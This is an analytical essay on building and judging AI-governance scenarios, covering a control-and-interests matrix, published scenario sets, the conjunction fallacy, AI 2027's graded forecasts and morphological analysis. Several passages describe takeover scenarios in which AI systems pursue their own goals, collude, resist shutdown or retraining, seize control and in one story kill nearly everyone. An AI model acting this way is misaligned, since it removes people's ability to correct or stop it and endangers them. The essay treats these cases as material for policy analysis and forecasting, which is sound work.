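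In a November 2023 essay for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, the futurist Jamais Cascio suggests a different safeguard. In his scenario Angel on the King's Shoulder, most people have no say over AI, but the systems can refuse their rulers' illegal or unethical orders. He calls this a benevolent dictatorship. This safeguard seems weaker than the charter, because whoever trains the system also decides what it will refuse.

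### Dispersed-narrow

A simple example shows how a market with many competitors could fail to serve everyone else. Suppose a safety check costs a supplier $10 million and prevents $400 million of expected harm, which would fall equally on all the suppliers because customers would lose trust in all of them. With four suppliers, each would avoid $100 million of harm by doing the check, so each has a selfish reason to pay for it. With 200 suppliers, each would avoid only $2 million and would do better to skip it. In general, if the check costs *c* and prevents a harm *H* shared equally among *n* suppliers, it pays only when *H*/*n* is greater than *c*, which here means fewer than 40 suppliers.

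This is one way a few selfish actors can serve the public better than many. It works only if the harm falls on the suppliers themselves, because even a single supplier would skip the check if strangers bore all the damage. Concentration usually hurts the public on prices, since a few sellers can keep them high and 200 competing sellers normally can't. Concentration can therefore help with some decisions and hurt with others, which is a reason to expect only a moderate correlation between the two axes.

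In the dispersed-narrow world, 200 organisations, including companies, ministries, militias and criminal gangs, control systems near the frontier. A dozen laboratories reach AGI in 2036, and open-weight copies are running almost everywhere within a year. Nobody can make much money from the models, so each company buys something the models need, such as medical records, patents on machine parts or a database of court decisions, and charges others to use it. The invented democracy's hospitals can choose among dozens of cheap models, but they pay 40 separate licence fees to run a diagnosis. Suppliers skip safety checks, and the gangs use the same models for fraud.

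The socialist writer Peter Frase worked out the logic of such an economy, which he called rentism, in his essay *Four Futures* (2011). He imagined that everyone has a machine that can make any object but has to pay the owner of each design. People would keep charging one another partly because nobody may own enough licences to meet all their own needs, so everyone needs income to pay everyone else. An owner who stopped charging would go broke, so the system continues even if most people dislike it. Frase didn't say how many owners there would be. Rentism could just as well describe three companies that own everything, but his argument about licences fits dispersed ownership best.

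People who own more licences than they need benefit, as do lawyers and criminals. But Frase saw a serious weakness in rentism. If machines do most of the work, people can't earn enough to pay the fees on which the owners' profits depend. The owners as a group would benefit from a tax that gave people money to spend, but each would prefer the others to pay it. A large AI accident could also end rentism by persuading governments to take control of the chips. Pavel and colleagues describe a similar scenario, the Wild Frontier, in which cheap AGI spreads to companies, states and criminals, some of whom train dangerous systems that more careful developers would avoid.

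### Dispersed-broad

The dispersed-broad world has almost the same history until 2033, when the largest economies pass two laws. One makes developers pay for any harm their systems cause, and the other gives customers the right to move their records to a new supplier for free. Under the liability law, a supplier whose system could cause $400 million of harm would now have to pay for all of it, so it will spend $10 million on the safety check to avoid that. The records law stops companies from making money by making it hard for customers to leave.

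By 2050, sixty companies, universities, groups of hospitals and other organisations run AI systems near the frontier. None has enough power to keep the others out, and cheap AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws make it hard to gain an advantage by attacking rivals. Customers gain the most. Early investors in AI lose money and some towns lose their main employers, because even decisions that favour most people leave others worse off.

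Supporters of "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) want something like this. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* develops the idea as one of two hopeful futures, the other being a world of advanced but controllable AI tools. The RAND scenario Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads is similar in that several countries develop AGI and widespread use helps society defend itself, but the United States and its allies also keep the best systems and chips from their rivals. People in the excluded countries are also affected, so a scorer might well rate several of the scenario's main decisions as narrow.

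The dispersed-broad world would become unstable if the next generation of AI cost 100 times as much to train, since most of the 60 would have to drop out. It would also be in danger if attacks became much cheaper than defences, or if developers moved to countries without liability laws.

### AI that nobody controls

All four worlds assume that people decide what AI does. Pavel and colleagues drop that assumption in their AGI Coup scenario. A few companies race to build AGI, use it to speed up their own research and neglect safeguards. The systems begin to pursue their own goals, coordinate with one another and make themselves so essential that people can't switch them off. They eventually set much of the world's policy for their own benefit.

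This scenario is in the centralised half of its original set because few companies developed the systems. That classification would mislead planners in the invented democracy, because their control axis concerns who can decide what the systems do, and by the end of the scenario the companies can't. If the planners counted the companies, they would find only a few, label control "concentrated", and look for policies to influence companies that had lost their power.

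Experts disagree about how likely such a takeover is. Pavel and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can learn goals their developers didn't intend, and early research suggesting that language models might collude. But they say their scenario assumes collusion on a larger scale than any research had shown, and they don't try to explain how the takeover would happen. The OECD (2024), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, recorded a similar disagreement among its experts. Several wanted more work on AGI and the risk of losing control of it, while others thought AGI already got too much attention. This disagreement gives scenario planners a reason to include a takeover among the possibilities they consider.

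The simplest way to include it is to add a third value, "uncontrolled", to the control axis. The scorers count a system near the frontier as uncontrolled if no person or organisation could retrain it, restrict its use or shut it down when it resisted. The world counts as uncontrolled if such systems make at least seven of the year's ten most consequential decisions, a threshold as arbitrary as the others. This also covers a case that Pavel and colleagues mention, in which people voluntarily hand over authority because the machines are more efficient, and later find that they can't take it back.

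Once control can be concentrated, dispersed or absent, its values no longer form a single scale. An uncontrolled world has no place on the scale from concentrated to dispersed, and it could develop from either kind of world. If the planners give it an illustrative 10% chance, the other four worlds, if equally likely, fall from 25% each to 22.5%. The check for independence then applies only to the remaining 90%.

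Crossing three values of control with two of interests gives six cells. In the uncontrolled-narrow world, the AI systems serve themselves, as in the AGI Coup. In the uncontrolled-broad world, they look after people, which is roughly the "machines-as-caretakers" future that Cascio thinks Angel on the King's Shoulder could lead to if AGI existed there. The difference would matter enormously to the people living in these worlds, but much less to a parliament choosing a budget in 2027, because later parliaments could do little in either world by 2050. One extra world covering both is therefore enough for this decision. Its writers should focus mostly on the 2030s, when the country's ministries could still notice that nobody was checking the systems' work.

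### Changing worlds and middle positions

Each world in the matrix describes 2050, but the invented country could move between worlds in the 23 years before then. It might spend the 2030s in a concentrated-narrow world, then move to a dispersed-narrow one after someone steals and publishes the leading models. If the chance of leaving the current world is 20% in every five-year period, the chance of staying in it from 2030 to 2050 is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. Even at this fairly low rate of change, a plan that relies on one world lasting is more likely than not to fail.

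For each world, planners can write down which other world its most likely breakdown would lead to. A large accident would push the dispersed-narrow world towards one of the two concentrated worlds, depending on who took over the chips and on what terms. The Centre for Future Generations shows such turning points by giving each of its AI scenarios two endings.

The matrix also leaves out the worlds in between, which may be common. Under the definitions used here, a world with 12 actors is neither concentrated nor dispersed, and one in which five of the ten decisions favoured most people is neither narrow nor broad. If each decision were an independent coin toss, the chance that four, five or six of the ten would favour most people is about 66%. Real decisions aren't independent, since the same people make many of them for the same reasons, so the results should fall at the extremes more often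 than coin tosses would, but the four corners may still not cover most of the possibilities.

Frase acknowledged that his categories were really scales "with many possible in-between points", but defended using the extremes because they show where each path leads. That is a fair reason to think with extremes, but a budget may have to work in conditions between them. One of the OECD's experts proposed writing "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities improve dramatically and everything else stays much the same. The invented democracy could add one such world, with 12 suppliers that treat it well on some matters and badly on others, and check that a policy that works in the four extreme worlds doesn't fail in this one.

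### Four published pairs of axes

The four tests applied earlier to the invented democracy's axes also help in reading other people's scenarios. The OECD used a pair of axes for a meeting on AI governance in October 2024. Pavel and colleagues, Cascio, and Frase also each base their reports and essays on a pair of axes.

| Pair of axes | Matters to the decision | Plausible ends | Causes, not verdicts | Independent |
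|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues: centralisation of AGI development; geopolitical outcome | Yes, for the United States | Deliberately extreme | Outcome axis fails | No |
| OECD: safety and responsibility; inclusion and access | Yes, but governments control much of both | Yes | Both axes fail | Doubtful |
| Cascio: whether people can refuse AI; whether AI can refuse people | Yes, for buyers of AI | Yes | Passes | Partly |
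| *Four Futures*: abundance or scarcity; equality or hierarchy | Only distantly | Deliberately extreme | Equality axis partly fails | Partly |

#### RAND's eight AGI scenarios

Pavel and colleagues define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, interviewed 26 AI and foreign-policy specialists, and revised the drafts. Their eight scenarios combine two axes. The first, divided into two levels, runs from a single leading developer to many. The second has four values, in which AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because someone halts its development.

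The outcome axis makes the scenarios less useful for judging policies. Suppose officials in Washington want to know whether to restrict exports of advanced chips. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads," the restrictions hold America's rivals back. In "Cold War 2," the United States and China each try to deny the other what it needs, and both build AGI anyway. The choice of column had already settled much of this difference, so comparing the two stories would tell a reader very little about when export controls work.

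The paper acknowledges that its axes "are not fully independent". For example, cheaper training would let more actors build AGI and make it harder for the United States to dominate, so the number of developers and the outcome are linked. The paper's labels can also mislead a smaller country. It classes Cold War 2 as decentralised, although two leading powers crowd out most competitors. A country that had to buy from one or the other would probably call that concentrated.

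The report is more useful when read backwards, from each story to the assumptions listed after it, because those assumptions include causes missing from the axes. AGI stays expensive in Cold War 2 and becomes cheap in the Wild Frontier. AI favours attackers in the New '90s, where the American government takes direct control of development, but favours neither side in the coalition scenario. A planner could build a better matrix by crossing the cost of AGI with the balance between attack and defence, since neither is a judgement of the outcome and there is no obvious reason for them to move together. Working back from outcomes, as Herman Kahn did, also suits the report's stated aim of getting policymakers to consider unlikely but enormous changes.

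#### The OECD's best and worst cases

The OECD used its scenarios at a meeting of its Global Strategy Group on 15 and 16 October 2024. Members and non-members discussed how the world might govern AI, with a focus on emerging and developing economies. The OECD's expert group on AI futures supplied a key input. The scenarios vary in how much the global governance system prioritises safety and responsibility, and how much it prioritises inclusion and access.

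Almost everyone wants more of both, so the four worlds are already ranked. The OECD describes one as ideal, one as the worst case and two as "suboptimal". Delegates therefore learn little about a policy from the ideal scenario or the worst case. The participating governments also partly decide the priorities of global governance, so those priorities belong among the choices being tested.

The two suboptimal scenarios are more informative because each gives up one aim for the other. Strict licensing might prevent dangerous uses of AI but also keep small firms and poor countries from building it, while wide access might let them build it but also help criminals. Delegates working through these scenarios would have to say how much safety they would trade for access. But the OECD assumes that safety and access conflict in these two scenarios and not in the ideal one. The axes can't explain that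 difference, so it must come from something else, such as safety testing that small developers can afford.

The OECD discussed competitive markets and shifts in global power as themes within every scenario. These would make better axes for the invented democracy, because it has little influence over them and they affect what it should buy. The published axes, control and interests, would be more useful later, when it describes the future it wants and works back from there.

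#### Cascio's questions about refusal

Cascio asks whether people can see what AI does in their lives and make choices about it, and whether AI can recognise that an order would break the law or violate human rights and refuse to carry it out. His answers give four worlds for 2040:

- Careful Choices: people can refuse AI, and AI can refuse people.
- AI as Infrastructure: people can refuse AI, but AI does as it is told.
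- Angel on the King's Shoulder: people can't refuse AI, but AI can refuse the people in charge.
- And Then It Got Worse: neither can refuse. Cascio thought this "depressingly close" to the 2020s.

These axes describe how systems and institutions work, leaving readers to judge the resulting worlds. Cascio favours one, Careful Choices, but he has to argue for it. The two axes also produce a world that a scale from good to bad would miss, in which the public has no say and machines restrain the rulers.

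The axes are probably correlated, though. Cascio doubts that developers would build AI that refuses orders unless they faced legal pressure, and thinks it would probably take an awful event to create that pressure. A public angry enough to demand such a law might well demand the right to opt out of AI too. If so, "Careful Choices" and "And Then It Got Worse" are more likely than the two mixed worlds. The axis about people also combines seeing what AI does with being able to choose. A patient might know that an AI system reads her scans but have no way to avoid it.

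Both questions matter for the invented democracy, whose ministries will sign long contracts for AI. But Cascio leaves open who controls the systems, so his worlds don't specify whether parliament will have three suppliers or 300.

#### Frase's four futures

Frase assumes that automation continues until the economy needs no human labour, and asks what kind of society follows. He distinguishes four outcomes by whether energy and raw materials are abundant or scarce, and whether people are equal or an elite rules. If people are equal, abundance leads to communism and scarcity to socialism, in which a government plans consumption. If an elite rules, abundance leads to rentism and scarcity to what he calls exterminism, in which the rich no longer need the poor as workers, fear them, and may end up killing them.

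In *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, a Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung interview about the essay and the book he later based on it, Frase said he meant the futures to exaggerate tendencies that already exist, so the ends of his axes are deliberately extreme. A world that needs no labour is also too remote to help much with dividing a 2027 budget, even if some forecasters think it could arrive well before 2050.

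The axes could vary separately up to a point, since geology and the price of solar panels don't depend on who rules. But Frase also argues that private capitalist production is terrible at conserving the environment. If he is right, a society that stays hierarchical in the way he describes is more likely to end up short of resources, which makes exterminism more likely than rentism.

Equality in his scheme is partly a cause, because it determines what people do about scarcity, and partly a value judgment. He classes both equal societies as socialisms and both unequal ones as barbarisms, however abundant they are. A policy that increases equality therefore counts as an improvement wherever it is tried. The interests axis for the invented democracy avoids this fault by scoring decisions rather than their results.

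Frase's scarcity axis is the more useful of the two for policy because it shows that two equally fair societies would need very different governments. With abundant resources, people could take what they wanted and the state could largely disappear. With scarce resources, he suggests giving everyone a tradable right to use a certain amount of energy and materials, and somebody would have to set and enforce the total.

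## Why the method gives contrasting worlds and not one forecast

Scenario writers put each of the four worlds near one end of each axis, so the worlds differ by design. Better evidence about what is likely wouldn't bring them closer together. The best single guess for the invented democracy in 2050 might be the in-between world with 12 suppliers, yet the four worlds leave it out. Leaving out the best guess would be a serious fault in a forecast, but it is useful for testing a plan, because a plan that suits the best guess may fail badly in other worlds.

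Suppose parliament is considering a contract that fixes the price of AI services for 20 years (all figures here are illustrative). In the concentrated-narrow world, where prices rise after 2039, the contract saves the country $4 billion compared with buying year by year. In the dispersed-broad world, where competition keeps pushing prices down, it costs $4 billion more. In a middle case with 12 suppliers, it breaks even. A cabinet that looked only at the middle case would conclude that the contract hardly matters, and might sign it for convenience. The two outer cases show that the contract could save or lose the country billions, depending on how the market develops.

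A set of worlds can be useful even if the real 2050 resembles none of them, as long as each is plausible and would strain the plan in a different way. Safety engineers similarly crash cars into concrete barriers because of what the crash reveals about the car, although very few journeys end that way. A matrix with four cells also has no middle cell that a minister could adopt as the forecast.

### Why a convincing story is usually an unlikely one

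The history of the concentrated-narrow world includes a merger, several abandoned competition cases and a price rise in 2039. Suppose it contains ten independent details like these, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. With 20 details, it would be about 1%.

In a good scenario, each event helps bring about the next, so the details aren't independent. If the opening event has an 80% chance, and each of the nine that follow has a 95% chance given everything before it, the whole story has a chance of about 50%. Coherence can therefore make a detailed story much more likely. But a story can never be more likely than its least likely detail, and adding a detail never raises its probability.

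This arithmetic applies to the story, not to the cell it illustrates. There could be a 25% chance that control in 2050 is concentrated and serves narrow interests, while the chance of the particular history with the merger and the 2039 price rise is far below 1%, because that history is only one way the world could reach that cell.

Most people's intuitions don't follow these rules. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. The students were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. When another group was asked which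 option they would bet $10 on, 56% still made it. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it on a similar test.

One objection is that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. But when Tversky and Kahneman added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Psychologists have continued to argue about how much of the result is explained by the habits of ordinary conversation.

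The experiment most relevant to scenarios avoids this problem because nobody saw both options. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension that year. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

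A similar experiment with 245 students produced a smaller effect. The average estimated probability was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

The link between the events seems to cause much of the error. In another problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the experimenters asked instead about two unrelated men, one who had had a heart attack and one who was over 55, the error rate fell to 29%. Scenario writers deliberately add such links because a world without them would be incoherent, so a well-written world will seem more likely than a poorly written one.

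Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating probabilities. They also noticed that success is easier to tell as a story than failure. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, but it can fail in dozens of ways that each seem too improbable to write about. In the invented concentrated-broad world, for example, the international agency's charter survives until 2050. Readers who find that history convincing may not have thought about all the ways the charter could have collapsed.

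### Whether to give the worlds probabilities

Planners disagree about whether to say how likely each world is. Opponents argue that probabilities draw attention to a single world. If a report gives the concentrated-narrow world 40% and the other three 20% each, ministers will tend to prepare for that one, even though it probably won't happen. Opponents also argue that nobody knows enough to justify such numbers. A workshop's 40% might come from an afternoon's discussion, yet in a briefing it looks the same as an insurer's 40% based on a century of records.

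Those in favour reply that anyone who spends money across several worlds is weighting them anyway. Suppose $100 million of public computing capacity would save the country $800 million in the concentrated-narrow world and nothing in the others. The purchase pays on average only if that world's probability is above 100/800, or 12.5%. A parliament concerned only with the average result would therefore be acting as if the probability were above 12.5% if it bought the capacity, and below 12.5% if it didn't. In general, a precaution that costs *c* and saves *L* in one world alone pays on average when that world's probability is greater than *c*/*L*.

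A government could instead choose the policy whose worst result is least bad, which requires no probabilities. This is a sensible way to avoid ruin, but it still weights the worlds, because it counts every world the writers included, however unlikely, and none that they left out. Choosing which worlds to include therefore replaces assigning probabilities, and it gets less scrutiny.

The other argument for probabilities is that scenarios without them can never be wrong. If 2050 looks like one of the four worlds, the writers can claim success, and if it looks like none of them, they can say they never predicted that it would. A planning office therefore cannot find out which of its judgements were bad.

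Even people who want probabilities have reason to be careful about when they ask for them. Psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes experiments in which people judged how likely various political futures were before and after a scenario exercise. In one, about whether Canada would hold together or break up, participants worked through detailed stories of how each outcome could come about. They then gave probabilities that added up to more than one, which is impossible for mutually exclusive outcomes. Experts were affected too. The more open-minded ones, apparently because they could see some merit in every story, were more susceptible than those who held firmly to one view of the world.

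This is the conjunction effect across a whole set of scenarios. Each story makes its own ending seem more likely, and nobody lowers their estimates for the others to compensate. If the invented democracy's planners rated their four worlds at 45%, 35%, 30% and 30%, the total would be 140%. Dividing each figure by 1.4 would bring the total to 100%, but the world with the most vivid story would still have too large a share. Tetlock's result concerns probability judgements, and separate experiments address whether scenario exercises improve decisions.

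The best compromise is probably to collect rough probabilities for the four cells privately before anyone reads the histories, and to show them to the cabinet only after it has tested its policies in every world. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made fewer conjunction errors when they thought in numbers of cases, so the question could be "Out of 100 possible versions of 2050, in how many would five or fewer actors control the best systems?" The answers needn't be precise. If everyone's figure for the concentrated-narrow world is between 20% and 40%, every estimate exceeds the 12.5% threshold for the computing capacity. If the figures run from 5% to 40%, the disagreement affects the decision, so the cabinet should hear about it.

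### AI 2027, a single dated story

The main alternative to a set of contrasting worlds is one detailed story with dates. The best-known example for AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with predictive accuracy as its stated goal. The project drew on trends, expert comments and about 25 tabletop exercises, and wrote the story one period at a time.

In the story, OpenBrain, an invented American company, is close to automating all its coding by early 2027. China steals its model, which intensifies the race. OpenBrain's systems then speed up their own development until, by December 2027, they far surpass people at every cognitive task. When the company finds signs that the systems are working against it, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, the systems take control, and in 2030 they kill nearly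 everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, and people stay in charge.

The authors never thought this exact story was likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland said they chose what they thought most likely on the biggest questions and filled in the rest with details they knew were improbable. For instance, he recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals the AI systems have in the story. He also put the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would kill all humans at less than 50%.

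Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have made *AI 2027* realistic. Lifland gave the example of a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the more likely option will leave it out every month, even though it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years (1 − 0.97^24). A story written this way would be unusually calm. Lifland thought *AI 2027* should probably have included more strange events, although critics would have found each one easy to attack.

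The authors tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months weren't enough to make the AI safe, but they couldn't find one whose international politics seemed realistic. Writing in such detail exposed this difficulty, which a short description of a "safe" world could have skipped. They included the second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident.

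Two endings still cover a much narrower range of futures than four contrasting worlds. Both lead to a deal between the United States and China under which one kind of AI runs nearly everything. When AXRP's interviewer raised a future in which many different AI systems trade with one another, Lifland said he hadn't been thinking about that many systems. The invented democracy could use the story to prepare for concentrated or uncontrolled AI, but would learn little about what to do if 200 organisations ran the best systems.

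### How the authors graded it

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 meant that reality was on schedule and 0.5 meant that it was moving half as fast as predicted. Overall, progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The project judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

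The average combines very different results. In the story, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. OpenBrain was three to nine months ahead of its rivals in the story, whereas the authors estimated the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. The shorter lead matters for a country worried about concentrated control because it leaves more companies near the frontier.

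The grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than what the systems could do. Progress on another measure, the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, was 1.04 times as fast as in one of the project's trajectories but 0.66 times as fast as in its originally published graph, which contained an error.

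In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project revised the estimate to 70–90% and used 75% as its working figure. The new assessment left out several old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks that the story had got badly wrong, so the rise from 65% doesn't simply mean that AI had sped up. The assessment also added some misses. In the story, China's government is merging the country's AI projects and making them a national priority by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. The largest error was in how prominent AI would be in public opinion, although the group suspected that it had chosen a poor survey to measure this.

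The story reaches superintelligence in December 2027, about 32 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would take about 49 months and arrive in mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the date to mid-2030. They treat this as only one source of evidence, and in the summer update the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his forecast for automated coding by just one month in response to the 75% figure.

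### What the grade can and can't show

The grade is good evidence that the authors' picture of 2025 was roughly right but too fast. It is much weaker evidence about the part of the story that alarmed people. The AI Futures Project explained in the scenario that its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending existing trends. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which the authors called much less predictable. Extending a trend correctly for a year doesn't show that it will bend upwards later. The authors thought the jump from AI that could mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpassed everyone at everything might take as little as a fifth of the time they described, or up to five times as long.

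The measure closest to this mechanism is how much AI speeds up AI research, and it is among the hardest to grade. The authors lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025 after a trial by METR, in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without. The lower starting point made progress over the year look further behind schedule. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that this had arguably made the grade too harsh.

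A single pace also assumes that reality is following the same route as the story, only more slowly. Someone who expects AI to stall well short of human experts could accept every score for 2025 and still reject what the story predicts next. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a similar point about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. Two people can expect the same test results and still disagree by years about when AI will match people, because one thinks the tests measure something less important. The story's two endings depend on whether its AI systems share their makers' goals, and a reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objected that the story's claims about this can't be graded the way test scores can.

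### What critics say

The most detailed criticism concerns the statistical models published alongside the story. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines the models' assumptions and argues that most of the problems remained in the updated version. It objects above all to people basing major life decisions on such models.

One of the main disputes is over how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete will grow. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubles in six months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together take 6/(1 − 0.9), or 60 months, after which the model predicts that AI can complete tasks of any length. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, reaching that point takes 120 months, and if the doubling time stays constant, the model never reaches it. A small change in one assumption can move the date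 by years, and a year or two of data can hardly settle which assumption is right. The AI Futures Project itself later called the disagreement over this acceleration a huge weakness of the method, and added two other ways of estimating the date.

Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of the technical criticisms but rejected almost all of the arguments against doing this sort of work. He also said that the models served mostly to explain the team's reasoning and hadn't determined the dates in the story. The story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. His median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Lifland's account protects the story from some of titotal's objections, but it also shows a practical weakness of long, dated scenarios. A story with hundreds of connected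 details is much harder to update than a numerical forecast, so it tends to keep its old date.

The title "AI 2027" also caused trouble, because many readers took the year as a firm prediction. The authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but their medians were later, so each of them thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of it. They added a note in November 2025 to correct the misreading. Lifland credited much of the story's success to the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote it to be more engaging. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, the features that made it engaging probably also made it seem more likely than it was.

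### Forecasting inside the worlds

Planners can keep the contrast between worlds and still make predictions that could prove wrong, for example by forecasting an indicator of which world is approaching. Suppose the invented democracy's planners ask whether ten or fewer organisations will be able to train a leading AI model at the end of 2030. They put the chance at 90% if the country is heading for either concentrated world and 30% if it is heading for either dispersed one. If they start by giving each of the four worlds a 25% chance, the overall chance of ten or fewer organisations is 60%.

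If the answer in 2030 is yes, each concentrated world rises to 37.5% (its 25% times 90%, divided by the overall 60%) and each dispersed world falls to 12.5%. The indicator can't separate narrow interests from broad ones, so the planners would need another indicator, perhaps one based on what suppliers charge customers who can't easily leave.

The planners can also use these numbers to check their assumptions before 2030. They can ask outside forecasters who haven't read the scenarios, and so haven't been influenced by them, for the chance that ten or fewer organisations will be able to train a leading model. The forecasters don't need to estimate anything about 2050. If *x* is the chance of concentrated control in 2050, the planners' figures imply an answer of 0.3 + 0.6*x*. An outside forecast of 45% would make *x* 25%, half of what the planners had assumed. Either they overestimated the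 chance of concentrated control, or their 90% and 30% estimates are wrong.

Another way is to ask conditional questions within each world. For example, if five or fewer actors control the best systems in 2035, what is the chance that the country's hospitals will pay more per diagnosis than they did in 2030? People who disagree about how concentrated control will become may still agree on the answer, and can then settle on a policy for that case. If they disagree about the answer too, the planners know they have to explain the economics of that world better.

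Conditional forecasts can be scored only when the condition comes true, so questions about 2050 would leave most of the four worlds permanently untested. Conditions that cover shorter periods help because the number of organisations near the frontier could rise and fall several times before 2050, and each change would let the planners check another group of answers. They could also write a dated account of 2027 to 2030 for each world, in the style of *AI 2027*, and grade all four every year. Predictions that appear in all four accounts would test the planners' general knowledge of AI, while those that differ would help show which world events were moving towards.

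## Handling more than two uncertainties

The planners fixed AGI's arrival at 2036 in all four of the invented democracy's worlds, although the date is one of their largest uncertainties. Other factors differed between the worlds even though nobody had chosen to vary them. For instance, an international agency runs the best AI system in the concentrated-broad world, but the concentrated-narrow world has no such agency. If a policy succeeded in one of these worlds and failed in the other, the planners couldn't be sure whether the agency or the breadth of interests was the cause.

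Morphological analysis lets planners consider more than two uncertainties explicitly. They list every combination of the uncertainties' possible values, strike out the inconsistent ones, and choose a few of the rest to develop into scenarios.

### From factors to combinations

Suppose the planners keep control and interests as factors and add two more: whether open-weight models are as good as the best closed ones in 2050, and whether a treaty requires a licence to run any system near the frontier.

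1. Give each factor a short list of values, only one of which can hold at a time. Here each factor has two.
2. List every combination that takes one value from each factor. Four factors with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16.
3. Compare each value with every value of the other factors, and ask whether the two could hold in the same world.
4. Strike out every combination that contains a pair that couldn't.
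5. Group the combinations that remain, or choose among them, to get a few worth writing up.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, call the comparison of pairs a cross-consistency assessment. In the example, two pairs fail. Excellent open-weight models don't fit with concentrated control, because every organisation with the hardware to run such a model counts as an actor, and far more than five would probably have it. These models don't fit with the treaty either, because governments could hardly enforce a licence for something anyone can download. Each failed pair appears in four combinations, and two combinations contain both, so the planners remove six and keep ten.

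Each new two-valued factor doubles the number of combinations, so *n* factors give 2^*n* combinations. The number of comparisons grows much more slowly, as 2*n*(*n* − 1), because planners compare values from only two factors at a time.

| Two-valued factors | Combinations | Pairs of values to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 40 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 9 | 512 | 144 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 420 |

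With up to five factors, planners may as well read through every combination. With more, checking pairs of outcomes for consistency saves work, because a single inconsistent pair rules out a quarter of the combinations.

Unlike the axes of a matrix, the factors don't have to be independent, because the planners account for any links between them when they strike out pairs. But the planners can only keep a pair or strike it out, so a combination with a 5% chance is either dropped or treated the same as every other combination on the list.

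### Five scenarios from 32 combinations

The Government Office for Science combined this method with the views of more than 70 experts to build its first AI scenarios in 2023. It started with five critical uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. It then tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

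Voting on individual scenarios is an awkward way to choose a diverse set, because diversity depends on how the scenarios differ from one another. Experts couldn't realistically compare whole sets instead, because there are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13. If each expert voted for a few favourites, every scenario with a popular theme would attract votes, and the winners could easily resemble one another. A quick check would be to count how many of the five uncertainties each pair of winners differs on.

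The June 2026 edition has six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Using only the ends of the scales gives 64 combinations, and using all five points gives 15,625. The office describes its methodology as the same as in 2023, but it reports counting combinations, making a shortlist and voting only for the earlier exercise. For 2026, it describes reviewing the uncertainties, building a new evidence base, updating the axes, and testing the narratives in expert workshops and peer review. Many themes carried over from the first set of scenarios, so the office probably revised those scenarios instead of narrowing down the combinations again.

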